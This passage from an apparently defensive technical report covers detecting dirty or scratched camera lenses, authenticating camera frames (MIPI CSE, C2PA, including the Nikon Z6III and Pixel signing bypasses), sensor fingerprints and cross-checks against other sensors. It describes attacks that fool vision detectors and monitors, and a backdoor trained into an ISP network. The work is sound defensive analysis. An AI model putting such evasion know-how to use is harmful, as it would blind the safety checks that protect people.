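A mark on a moving camera's lens stays still in the image. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008) used this fact to build a two-step test in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*. Their program adds up the differences between frames to find a region that hardly changes, then checks whether the region has blurred edges, as an out-of-focus mark would. Motion also helps reveal what the mark hides, because pixels hidden in one frame are likely to appear in others (*Let's See Clearly*, 2021). Neither method works while the car is parked.

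The yard camera's scene stays still too, so the operator has to change something about the camera instead. The table applies the earlier formulas for lens marks to a 1-millimetre speck, 12 millimetres in front of a lens with a focal length of 6 millimetres and an opening of 3:

| Change | Objects in the scene | Width of the speck's spot on the sensor | Light blocked at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
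| None | Normal size | 2 mm | 11% |
| Opening halved | Normal size | 1.25 mm | 44% |
| Focal length and opening doubled (zoom) | Twice the size | 7 mm | 3% |

Halving the lens opening makes the speck look smaller and much darker. Zooming in spreads it so widely that it almost disappears, while a real object would look bigger. Focusing closer also helps tell them apart, because it blurs the yard but makes the speck slightly sharper.

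Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, photographed scenes through curtains and wire mesh at different apertures. They could separate the curtain or mesh from the scene with two photographs if they knew the distance to each, and with three if they did not.

Many cheaper cameras have a fixed zoom, focus and aperture, so the operator can change only the lighting to check the lens. At night, the camera's infrared lamps light a cobweb on the dome far more strongly than they light the yard. If a pale haze disappears when the operator switches the lamps off for a second, something close to the camera probably caused it. Fog and insects can also cause a haze that disappears this way, so the operator should repeat the test on another night.

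### Soiling classification and segmentation

A soiling classifier labels a whole image or a square tile of it as clean or dirty. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so it also shows where the dirt is and how much of the view it hides. Both detect the kinds of mud, water drops and dust in their training data.

*WoodScape* (2019), a collection of fisheye images from cars in the United States, Europe and China, introduced soiling detection as a task for driving datasets. The public part contains 5,000 soiling images, with each pixel labelled clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), Beránek, Diviš and Gruber trained nine segmentation networks on these images. The networks labelled between 91.2% and 94.0% of pixels correctly, and a larger version of the best one reached 94.5%. These scores are not directly comparable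 with the 87.4% scored by an older method that labels tiles of 4 × 4 pixels, because its developers trained and tested it on the full collection of 76,448 images.

Beránek and colleagues also found serious problems in the data. The images come in sequences of seven or eight nearly identical frames, and the original split put frames from the same sequence in both the training set and the test set, so a network could score well by memorizing the scene. The researchers made a new split that keeps each sequence together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. They removed such images from some of the training sets but not from the test set, so even the new scores partly measure agreement with flawed labels.

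Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network detects faint marks. Only 12% of the pixels are in the transparent class, so a network that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score 88%. A thin film or translucent sticker would most likely fall into that class. Buyers should therefore ask for a separate score for each class.

Simulated dirt avoids the labelling problem because its position is known exactly. *Occluded nuScenes* lays WoodScape's soiling patterns over clean driving images and blurs the scene beneath them. A developer could do the same with clean frames from the yard, but a network trained this way must still be tested on real dirt.

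### Tracking sharpness by region

The operator can split the picture into a grid, measure the local gradient in each block and divide it by that block's baseline for the same lighting. This method needs no training images. A smear lowers the ratio in a few neighbouring blocks, while a focus fault or an even film lowers it almost everywhere. Fog lowers it more in distant parts of the scene than in near ones.

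Like the whole-image checks, this one needs detail to measure, so it works best on blocks that contain a fence, a painted line or a doorway. Harmless changes can also affect the reading. A plain white lorry can hide the detail in a block, and a sharp shadow can raise the reading because, as Mantini and Shah point out, changes in lighting create edges just as objects do. The grid also doesn't distinguish a greasy patch from an etched one, so the reading has to be repeated after cleaning.

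### Averaging frames to expose fixed residue

Gu and colleagues describe a dirty lens with a short equation:

recorded light = scene × share transmitted + surrounding light × scattering

Dirt on a lens blocks some of the light from the scene and adds haze. To measure both effects, researchers spent five minutes carrying a camcorder with fingerprints, dust and raindrop residue on its lens through a park. Every part of the picture recorded a similar mixture of content over the 7,200 frames, so the average of the frames should have varied smoothly across the picture. The researchers' program fitted a smooth surface to this average and treated large departures from it as dirt. The average gradient then gave the share of light transmitted, so a gradient at 60% of its expected value meant that the dirt was letting through about 60% of the light.

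Suppose the brightness levels in the car's view have a standard deviation of 50, and the view changes completely every second. Five minutes then provide 300 independent views, so the average has a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √300, or about 2.9 levels. At a mean level of 100, a speck that blocks 11% of the light lowers the average by 11 levels and stands out clearly. It would take about 42 minutes for a speck that blocks 3% to stand out by three standard deviations.

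The assumption of similar content fails for the yard camera because the gate is always in the same place, so the operator has to compare the average with one from commissioning. Dust may also be on the sensor, where washing the lens won't remove it. *Removal of Image Artifacts Due to Sensor Dust* locates this dust using several images from one camera, even at different settings.

### Testing the optics with a known target or light

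Using a target of known brightness avoids having to estimate the brightness of the scene. Gu and colleagues photographed black and white stripes on paper 16 times, moving the pattern each time so that every pixel recorded both colours. A black stripe sends almost no light, so the light a pixel records there comes from scattering. The difference between each pixel's highest and lowest levels gives the light transmitted.

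For example, a pixel might record 200 on white and 4 on black when the lens is clean, a difference of 196. If it later records 170 and 30, the difference is 140, so the lens is transmitting about 71% as much light as before, and scattered light has risen from 4 to 30. The exposure has to be the same in both tests.

Paper stripes are too dim to reveal every fault, and testing for flare requires a small, bright light source. Gu and colleagues report that their method only partly removes flare from strong lights such as the sun, because their equation doesn't include the flare's direction.

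*Identifying defects in optical detector systems based on extent of stray light* (Lu, Rinehart and Grabe, 2021), a patent assigned to the self-driving car company Waymo, describes a test for defects in a camera's optics. The software first locates a bright object, such as the sun or a headlamp. The car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location and heading. A second picture at a lower exposure can show the object's true outline. The software then turns every pixel above a chosen level white and the rest black, and measures how far the connected white area extends from the object's centre. If it extends further than expected, the optics probably have a defect.

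The sun's disc is about 0.53 degrees wide, so it should cover about 11 pixels on a camera with 20 pixels per degree. Lu and colleagues also allow the software to measure the white area instead of how far it extends, but area would be a poor measure for scratches because a streak 200 pixels long and 3 wide has the same area as a round glow with a radius of only 14 pixels.

The expected amount of flare has to be measured with a clean camera. The patent suggests doing this in an integrating sphere, a hollow ball whose white interior surrounds the camera with even light except for one black opening. Any light the camera records in the opening is stray light. If a picture contains no bright object, the patent allows the software to request another picture, report that the test was impossible or conclude that there is no defect. With the last option, the software would pass a scratched lens whenever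 the picture had no bright object. The patent reports no detection rates.

### Looking for streaks tied to the lens

A scratch on the lens causes a streak beside a bright light, and the streak keeps the same angle wherever the light is. The monitor can therefore look for scratches by recording the angle of every such streak and checking whether one angle recurs.

If streak angles were random, a second streak would fall within 5 degrees of the first about one time in 18. Three more streaks would all do so about one time in 5,800. Angles in real scenes are less random, because reflections on a wet road usually run straight down the image below each lamp. Wiper marks and the edges of the lens opening can also produce streaks at fixed angles. The monitor should therefore look for an angle that was absent from the baseline and persists on dry nights.

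This check takes little computation, but it needs lights in many parts of the view. In the optical model that He and colleagues used for scratch attacks, the streak weakens as the lamp moves away from the line of the scratch. A single street lamp at the edge of the yard could fail to reveal a scratch that an arriving lorry's headlamps would show.

### Lens telemetry

Lens telemetry is a log of measurements from the optical front end. Some of it comes from parts that the camera already has:

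| Reading | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Focus motor position | A lens that has moved away from its normal focus | Dirt, and a lens that has slipped without moving the motor |
| Heater current and housing temperature | A failed heater, and so a risk of ice or condensation | Dry dirt |
| Washer pressure and fluid level | An empty tank or a blocked nozzle | Dirt that the washer cannot remove |
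| Housing switch | Someone opening the camera without a work order | Anything done to the outside |

Readings from parts such as the focus motor and washer are most useful when compared with the picture. If sharpness falls and the focus motor has moved, staff should check the focus before sending someone to clean the camera. If the washer ran normally but sharpness did not recover, the dirt is stubborn or the cover is damaged. Altered firmware could falsify any reading that passes through the camera, so it is worth wiring a housing switch separately to the alarm panel, even though this requires extra cable.

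Ultrasonic cleaners can also check the lens cover directly. A piezoelectric element, which changes shape under voltage, vibrates the cover to throw off water. According to Texas Instruments (2022), its controller can detect contamination without analysing images, monitor temperature and check for chips or cracks. Texas Instruments (2024) says the automatic mode starts cleaning when it detects added mass on the cover. This method might also detect a sticker, but probably not a shallow scratch, which removes almost no mass.

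### What vehicle cleaning systems can do

Vehicles use several cleaning methods because no single one removes everything. Waymo (2021) listed water-repellent films, bodywork shaped to guide the airflow, pulses of air and a wiper for its fifth-generation sensors. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) adds heating for winter. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its sixth-generation cars, which have built-in camera cleaning and rely on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited. The announcement gives no measurements of how well the cleaning works.

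According to the Texas Instruments user guide, ultrasonic cleaning is highly effective against water and ice and improves visibility through mud, though the guide suggests adding a water jet where cleaning has to be thorough. Sabry and colleagues put the price of ultrasonic cleaning above €100 per camera, more than their whole air system cost. Heated housings from the film industry can cost several thousand euros each. In Sabry and colleagues' test, the detector still missed the pedestrian in more than half of the frames with the air jet, so a cleaning system should check whether the cleaning worked.

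None of these systems repairs a scratch, and a wiper that drags grit across the cover can make one.

### Finding a scratch that appears only under bright lights

The table predicts how each method would respond to a scratch like those in He and colleagues' SLASH attack, judging by how the method works:

| Method | Without a bright light | With a bright light | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soiling segmentation | Misses it | Unreliable, since WoodScape has no class for scratches | Labelled images and a graphics processor |
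| Sharpness by region | Misses it | Unreliable, since the streak adds edges of its own | A baseline for every block |
| Averaging frames | Misses it | Dilutes it | Minutes or hours of varied footage |
| Striped target | Probably misses it | Not applicable | A visit to the camera |
| Stray-light and streak checks | Cannot test for it | Can detect it if the light is in the right place | A clean reference, plus a lamp for the yard |
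| Telemetry | Misses it | Misses it | Sensors, wiring and logging |

Averaging frames can hide a moving streak. If the streak adds 80 levels to a pixel in one frame out of 200, the pixel's average rises by only 0.4 levels.

A glance at the picture by day will usually reveal nothing wrong. The cover may also look clean, since such scratches are, according to He and colleagues, hard to notice without close inspection at a favourable angle or in favourable light. Shining a light from the side helps because smooth glass reflects the beam away from the inspector's eye, while a scratch scatters some of it towards the eye and shows up as a bright line. The inspector should move the light around the cover, since a scratch may catch it from one side only. To check whether the scratch affects the picture, the inspector can watch the picture at night while a colleague carries a small bright lamp across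 the view.

Mantini and Shah mention that an international airport can have more than 3,000 cameras. At ten minutes per camera, inspecting 3,000 of them would take 500 hours. Such a site could inspect every camera at installation and after service, and at other times inspect only those that the streak check flags.

A scratch does not prove deliberate tampering. In *Removing Image Artifacts From Scratched Lens Protectors*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that protective covers, especially plastic ones, scratch easily by accident. They also report that the marks vary widely and that flare appears only occasionally. The shape of a streak is therefore weak evidence of intent.

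### Clean, then measure again

Dirt and damage can look the same in the picture but need different responses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classes lens damage as a hardware fault and outside interference as an environmental one, and the two fall under different vehicle safety standards. Cleaning the lens is the simplest way to tell dirt from damage. In Lu and colleagues' patent, if stray light persists after a wipe, the software can change its diagnosis from dust to a crack and recommend replacing the lens.

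For the yard camera, the procedure could be:

1. **Detect.** When a reading stays outside its normal range, save the frames and telemetry. Check that nothing in the yard has changed and that the focus motor is in its usual position.
2. **Photograph the cover.** Cleaning may destroy evidence of tampering.
3. **Clean.** Rinse off grit before wiping, and note what comes off. A sticker that peels away cleanly is still tampering.
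4. **Measure again.** Repeat the sharpness and lamp tests in the same light and camera mode.
5. **Clean once more** if the readings have improved but remain outside the normal range.
6. **Treat a mark that survives as damage or tampering.** Inspect the cover with an angled light, replace it and keep the old one. If the mark remains with a new cover, the fault is inside the camera.

The following readings are illustrative. Sharpness is a percentage of each region's baseline, and 90% or more is normal. Streak length is measured while someone carries a lamp through the region, and up to 40 pixels is normal.

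| Region | Sharpness before washing | Sharpness after washing | Streak before washing | Streak after washing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 55% | 97% | 90 px | 30 px |
| Upper right | 80% | 98% | 60 px | 25 px |
| Upper left | 81% | 98% | 180 px | 175 px |
| Lower right | 60% | 63% | 35 px | 33 px |

Washing solved the problem at the gate and in the upper right, so dirt was the likely cause there. The lower right is still blurred but has no long streak, so staff should look for a clear film, an etched patch or a fault inside the camera.

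Washing restored sharpness in the upper left to 98%, so that area would pass if staff checked only sharpness. But the streak hardly changed, which suggests a scratch. The operator should replace the cover and repeat the lamp test before accepting a new baseline.

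## Authenticating the camera and its frames

Altered firmware can falsify the readings that most monitors rely on, and an intruder on the video link can replace the frames. Authentication uses cryptography to check that each frame came from the expected camera, that the camera was running approved software, and that nobody changed the frame on its way to the model.

No single check covers the whole path, so a well-protected system carries out several in order:

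| Check | Tampering it stops | Tampering that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed firmware | Installing altered firmware | Taking over approved firmware while it runs |
| Attestation of the sensor | Swapping the sensor for another device | Anything in front of a genuine sensor |
| Protected control commands | Sending the sensor false settings | Harmful commands from a compromised computer |
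| Integrity tag and counter on each frame | Altering, injecting or replaying frames | Changes made before tagging or after checking |
| Verification of ISP settings and model weights | Replacing a tone table or a model | A backdoor that was present at approval |

### Secure boot and signed firmware

When a camera with secure boot starts, a small program stored permanently in its chip checks the digital signature on the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the camera is running. If a signature is wrong, the camera stops. Only the manufacturer has the private key that creates valid signatures, so an attacker cannot sign altered firmware. The Lenovo webcams described earlier did not check signatures on new firmware.

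*Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes a research camera that also encrypts each program in this chain. The camera derives its signing key from tiny manufacturing differences in its chip each time it starts. If it derives the wrong key, whoever verifies the footage will notice that the signatures are wrong.

Most cameras store their keys instead, and the scheme fails if the key is poorly protected. Jang (2025) reports in *Signing Right Away* that the security company ElcomSoft broke Canon's and Nikon's image authentication by extracting private signing keys from camera firmware. A buyer should ask whether each camera has its own key and keeps it in a security chip.

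An old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the camera should refuse to install any version older than the one it has.

### Attestation of the sensor

To check a sensor's identity, the computer sends it a challenge, usually a fresh random number. The sensor signs the challenge with its private key, and the computer verifies the signature with a public key it already trusts. An attacker can't reuse a recorded signature because the next challenge will be different. Packt's *Sensor authentication* describes this check as a condition for accepting any data from the sensor.

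Attestation can also cover the software on a device, but only as it was at the moment of the check. *Vronicle* (2021), a system for producing videos of verifiable origin, dealt with this in a phone app by requesting one attestation before recording and another afterwards. The operator of a yard camera that records all year could repeat the check every few minutes and after every restart.

### Why a CRC does not stop an attacker

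Many camera links carry a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short number that the sender calculates from the data. If electrical noise changes a bit, the receiver calculates a different number and detects the error.

However, the calculation involves no secret. In a simplified check that adds up the pixel levels, four pixels with levels of 12, 20, 30 and 46 give 108. An attacker who changes the 20 to 12 can also change the check value to 100, and the receiver will find nothing wrong. A real CRC is more elaborate, but anyone can calculate it.

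A keyed tag, also called a message authentication code (MAC), depends on the data and on a secret key that only the sensor and the receiver hold. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, and even if the tag is only 32 bits long, just one guess in 4.3 billion would succeed. At 30 guesses per second, trying every possible tag would take four and a half years, and each failure could raise an alarm.

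The tag should also cover a frame number, because otherwise an attacker could replay a recorded frame with its valid tag. A receiver expecting frame 9,001 rejects a recording of frame 4,000, and if the attacker renumbers the recording, its tag no longer matches.

### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

CSI-2 is the most common interface between image sensors and processors. In its standard form it neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels, so Jang warns that a device inserted into the link can feed fabricated video to the processor. The MIPI Alliance, the industry body behind CSI-2, has published four specifications to close this gap:

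- **Camera Security** authenticates the components and sets up secret keys for each session.
- **Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0** adds keyed tags to image data, with optional encryption.
- **Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE)** does the same for commands to the sensor.
- **Camera Security Profiles** defines common sets of options, so that products from different makers work together.

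In the car, the computer first authenticates the sensor through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol from general computing. The two sides identify themselves with certificates or a key they already share. They then agree on session keys, and the sensor uses one to tag its frames. The computer recalculates each tag and compares it with the one the sensor sent. Because each session uses new keys, frames recorded in an earlier session fail this check.

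MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Service Extensions* separates safety functions from security functions. Version 1.0 provided a CRC, a frame counter and a timeout, which detect damaged, repeated and missing data. Version 2.0 added the keyed tags in April 2024. A data sheet that lists only "CRC and frame counter" therefore describes protection only against accidental faults, since an attacker can recalculate the CRC and renumber the frames.

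Encryption can't replace a tag either. The framework's optional encryption, AES in counter mode, hides the picture from an eavesdropper, but flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted picture. Someone who knows where the gate appears could therefore alter that area without decrypting it, though the tag would expose the change.

Commands need protection because a genuine sensor with the wrong settings will still attach valid authentication tags to bad frames. An intruder could set a 200-millisecond exposure that blurs anyone walking past or, on many sensors, replace the scene with a built-in test pattern. Ideguchi (2025), of the Japanese research institute AIST, lists command integrity and authenticity as requirements for car image sensors. CCISE arrived last, in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, so sensors designed earlier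 either protect their commands in some other way or leave them unprotected.

The protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* contrasts this with methods such as MACsec, which secure each link separately and leave the data exposed in any device between two links. The yard camera has its sensor and ISP in one housing, so the framework would protect only a few centimetres of the data's path. The video needs separate protection on the building's network, such as signing or an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity.

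### Protecting all or part of a frame

Calculating tags takes power, which heats the sensor and adds noise to the picture. An 8-megapixel sensor sending 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames per second produces about 2.9 gigabits per second. The framework's "efficiency" option, which has tags but no encryption, is for sensors that typically run below 2 gigabits per second. Faster sensors would normally use the "performance" option, which requires dedicated circuits.

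A sensor can also tag only part of each frame. In *Security framework protects automotive image sensor data*, Hawkes and Wietfeldt present this as a way to reduce heat and preserve image quality. In *Streamlining Camera Security Validation Framework Using Synopsys MIPI CSE v2.0 VIP*, Elias and Pisipati (2024) list three options: protecting the full frame, a pattern of lines or a pattern of pixels.

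How much security partial protection provides depends on whether the attacker can predict the pattern. Suppose the sensor protects a tenth of the lines, and an attacker wants to erase a person who is 85 lines tall. If the sensor chooses lines at random for every frame, the chance of missing all the protected ones is

0.9⁸⁵ ≈ 0.013%

If the sensor always protects every tenth line, an attacker can erase a person from the other nine, leaving only thin stripes that a detector may well ignore. A patent application, *Systems and Methods for Authenticating Image Data* (2021), describes a sensor that authenticates a sparse set of pixels and lets the receiving computer change the selection over a secure channel. A buyer offered partial protection should ask how often the pattern changes and whether an outsider could work it out. Full protection is safer if the sensor can stay cool enough.

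The designer also decides whether the sensor sends a tag for each message, each type of data or each whole frame. With one tag per frame, the computer cannot verify anything until the last row arrives. This adds little delay if the detector needs the complete frame anyway.

### Which sensors offer these checks

Regulation is pushing car makers towards authenticated sensors. UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, lists threats such as unauthorised replacement sensors, added hardware that intercepts data, and manipulated sensor readings. According to *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2024), the regulation was binding for vehicles sold in 64 countries as of July 2024.

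Sensor makers began adding security features before the MIPI framework existed. onsemi (2023) says some of its driver-assistance sensors have had them since 2018. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2023) announced a 17-megapixel car sensor that could authenticate itself and detect altered images and control messages. Its IMX828, announced two years later, offers the same three functions (Sony Semiconductor Solutions, 2025). They are optional on both sensors, so a buyer cannot tell from the model number alone whether a camera has them.

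Support for CSE 2.0 itself is more recent. Traiger (2025), in *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard*, reports that OmniVision's 8-megapixel OX08D20 image sensor supports it, with samples from November 2025 and mass production planned for the last quarter of 2026. The receiving processor must support it too. Neustadter and Kalra (2026), in *Securing Camera Data*, describe circuit designs that the chip-design company Synopsys offers to processor makers to add this support.

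All of this evidence comes from suppliers or the body that wrote the standard. It shows that car makers can buy such sensors but not how many cars have the checks switched on. Only MIPI members can obtain the full specifications, which makes outside review harder.

The buyer should also ask what the computer does when a frame's tag fails verification. If it silently drops the frame, an attacker who can corrupt the link can still leave the car without camera images, so the driving software has to treat a run of rejected frames as a camera failure.

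### Verifying ISP settings and model weights

An authentic frame can still go through an altered ISP or reach a replaced model. To prevent this, the manufacturer calculates a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each approved file and signs the list of hashes. The files include the ISP's colour and tone tables, any neural network in the ISP and the detector's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The computer recalculates the hashes at start-up and whenever it loads a file. Changing even one weight completely changes the file's hash.

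This check would catch the altered tone table described earlier. It should cover the copy in memory as well as the stored file, because an intruder may change only the one in memory.

Exposure time and white balance change constantly, so the system can't check them against a fixed hash. It can instead set permitted ranges and compare the commanded values with those the sensor reports. Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* explains that onsemi's sensors use keyed tags to protect important settings reported alongside the video. If the computer commanded an exposure of 10 milliseconds and an authenticated report shows 200, someone may have interfered with the command. Authenticated reports also make the exposure log much better evidence, because nobody can change the values on the link without detection.

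### The Nikon Z6III signs a picture it did not take

MIPI's tags let the processor verify live frames as it receives them, but someone who opens the saved file later needs a signature attached to it. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for adding a signed record of origin and edits to an image.

Nikon (2025) added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware 2.00 on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that, contrary to the company's claim, the feature did not let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

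The Z6III's multiple-exposure mode combines several pictures into one. Horshack used it to combine a new exposure with a stored picture from a second Z6III without signing enabled. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that the first camera signed the result, although almost everything visible in it came from the second. Later that month he obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

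heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Horshack bypassed the cryptography without having to break it. The key was genuine and the signature was mathematically correct. Nikon had even anticipated a similar problem, since its launch announcement says that the camera adds no provenance information to pictures edited in the camera. Multiple exposure was another way for old pixels to reach the signing step, and Nikon had left it open.

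Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. It then revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had used the function honestly also lost their proof of origin.

Revocation did not immediately stop the false signatures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* gives two reasons. A camera that already had a certificate could continue to sign pictures until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available validation tools also did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so they still accepted the pictures. When Horshack switched that check on, his pictures correctly failed validation.

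The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists changes including a fix for overexposed photos, but none related to signing.

Other makers have continued with C2PA. Canon (2026) launched a C2PA service for news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It adds trusted timestamps, which can help a verifier separate pictures signed before a key was stolen from those signed afterwards. Timestamps would not have saved Nikon's certificates, because the flaw was there from the start.

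A valid signature shows that the camera captured a frame only if the designers blocked every other way for pixels to reach the signing step. Evaluators should list and try each of these routes, including stored clips, test patterns, overlays and combined exposures. They should also test the verifier with a revoked certificate.

### A false signature from an attested phone

A camera can also produce false signatures even when none of its photographic functions is flawed. Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. Yet *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with a signature that identifies it as an unedited photograph from that app.

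The phone's attestation had correctly reported that the start-up software was unaltered and the security updates were current. Buchanan had taken control of the phone after it started, which attestation could not reliably detect. The private key never left the security chip, but someone in control of the phone can use the chip to sign any file.

Jang proposes a design that would make this harder. The processor would receive authenticated frames from the sensor, then process and sign them inside a trusted execution environment, an area isolated from the main operating system. An attacker who controlled only the operating system could not then submit other pixels. Jang calls the resulting proof unforgeable, but that is too strong because the design still depends on the isolated area having no flaws.

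A security camera has the same weakness if its operating system supplies the frames for signing. Installing updates promptly therefore matters even if the camera has secure boot and a well-protected key.

### Sensor noise as a second check

Older cameras without attestation still have a physical fingerprint. A sensor's pixels differ in sensitivity, often by about 1%, and the pattern stays fairly stable for years. Forensic analysts call this photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). They filter out the scene to leave the noise, average it over many frames to obtain the pattern, and measure how closely the noise in a new frame correlates with the pattern.

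Suppose the pattern varies by 1.2 levels and the other noise in a frame by 4. With a perfect record of the pattern, the correlation for a frame from the right camera is

1.2 ÷ √(1.2² + 4²) ≈ 0.29

For a frame from an unrelated camera, the correlation should be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √*N* for *N* pixels. For an area of 512 × 512 pixels, the standard deviation is about 0.002. Even if compression reduced the correlation for a frame from the matching camera to 0.02, it would still be about ten standard deviations above zero.

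This calculation explains why the method can be very accurate on good images, but real footage often doesn't meet its assumptions. Strong compression removes the pattern, while resizing and image stabilisation move it out of alignment. Processing in recent phones can also leave similar traces in different phones of the same model, which causes false matches. Accuracy on original photographs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on compressed video from a yard. The operator should measure the false-alarm rate with footage from that camera and from another camera of the same model.

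Another problem is that the yard scene is still, so averaging frames preserves the fence as well as the noise pattern. Staff can avoid this by recording the pattern at installation, with an evenly lit white surface in front of the lens.

Every picture from the camera contains its sensor's fingerprint, so an attacker with enough pictures can estimate the pattern and add it to a fabricated frame. Analysts can sometimes expose the forgery if they have the pictures the attacker used, because the estimate also contains leftover noise from them. A replayed recording passes the check without forgery because the same sensor made it. The fingerprint can help detect a swapped sensor or examine old footage, but it cannot replace a secret key.

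### Cameras for nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses authenticated cameras in nuclear facilities to check that nobody secretly moves nuclear material between inspections. It may have to guard against the facility's own staff, who can be near the camera every day.

The IAEA combines cryptography with physical protection. Its cameras authenticate and encrypt their images and sit in sealed housings designed to show whether anyone has opened them. Inspectors check the seals as well as the pictures. The housing matters because someone with months of undisturbed access to a circuit board has a much better chance of extracting a key or inserting false data before the camera signs it.

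The yard can copy the principle cheaply by putting a numbered seal across the housing, recording the number and having staff check it each time they clean the dome. A broken seal without a matching work order is a reason to stop trusting the camera's key, even if every signature is still valid.

### Authentic data from dishonest light

Ideguchi lists incoming light among the assets of an image sensor, along with image data and commands. No authentication tag can protect the light, so a frame that contains a projected ghost or a streak from a scratched cover gets a valid tag, just as a clean frame does.

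Some makers have begun to check the scene as well. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also tests whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject or a flat picture on a screen. As of December 2026, this test works only for still images. It also addresses only one kind of deception. It would not catch a smeared camera dome, for example, because the yard seen through it is still three-dimensional.

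Signed models have a similar limit. If a supplier trains the Neural Invisibility Cloak backdoor into an ISP network before the manufacturer approves it, the compromised network will pass the hash check on every start because it hasn't changed since approval. The manufacturer has to search for backdoors before signing, and should record who trained the network and on which images.

Authentication shortens an investigation. Suppose the yard camera's exposure time suddenly halves while every tag and hash remains valid. Staff can then look for a lamp before they check for a forged log or a replaced video stream.

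## Checking a camera against other sensors

Checking a camera against a second source of information can expose false light that authentication misses, but only if the same attack doesn't mislead both.

### Why two monitors may be little better than one

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either of them reacts. An attack gets through only if both miss it:

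share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the pair misses 1%, because the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first. If the second misses half of those attacks, the pair misses 5%. If the two fail on nearly all the same attacks, the pair misses close to 10%, and the second monitor adds almost nothing.

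The separate miss rates of two monitors don't show how well they work as a pair. In a trial of 1,000 attacks, each monitor might miss 100. If both missed about ten of the same attacks, that would suggest their failures are independent. If both missed 90 of the same attacks, the second monitor would add little, because it would catch only ten of the 100 that the first one missed.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of clips, independently of the other, the pair wrongly flags about 2%. Raising an alarm only when both flag a clip cuts this to 0.01%, but then an attack succeeds if either monitor misses it, which happens 19% of the time.

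Sensors can fail together for reasons unrelated to light. Two yard cameras on different walls are hard to dazzle with one lamp, but if they are the same model on the same network, one firmware flaw can expose both to attack.

### What each source can contradict

| Second source | What it can check | What could mislead it along with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Camera of the same model | Everything in the shared view | Light that reaches both lenses, a shared firmware flaw, a pattern that fools the shared detector |
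| Camera with different optics or spectrum | Most objects in the shared view | A real decoy in the scene, a shared network |
| Radar | Distance and speed of obstacles | A decoy that also reflects radio waves |
| Lidar | Distance and shape of obstacles | A physical decoy, dirt on both covers |
| Map | Permanent signs and road layout | A wrong position or an outdated entry |
| The camera's own earlier frames | Sudden changes | Anything that changes slowly or was there from the start |

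Adding a camera with different optics helps because many attacks depend on the details of one camera. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* notes that its stripes usually fail on cameras with a different focal length, exposure, sensor size or mounting height. But Baidu's Apollo driving software prioritizes its telephoto camera when it reads traffic lights, so an attacker could target only that one. A second camera provides little protection if the software uses it only when the first gives no result.

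Some sensors are less independent of the camera than they look. For example, many lidars use near-infrared light, which a camera without an infrared-cut filter also records. For the yard, a thermal camera is a better check because it detects body heat, which a visible lamp barely changes. It should still have its own mounting, power supply and network connection.

Comparing a frame with earlier ones needs no extra sensor, but it is the weakest check. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, replaced all or part of a driving frame and compared the result with the frame before it. Comparing colours exposed a completely false frame almost every time. But when they pasted in only a small stop sign or red light, using a large public collection of driving videos, the colour check and a motion check both did no better than guessing. In another demonstration,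 both checks reacted when a false picture appeared and when it disappeared, but not in between, because each false frame matched the one before it.

### DoubleStar: an attack on the comparison itself

A stereo camera might seem to contain its own check, because two lenses view the same scene. But its software needs both images to calculate distance from the shift in an object's position between them:

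distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses ÷ shift

The result is only right if the software has matched the same object in both.

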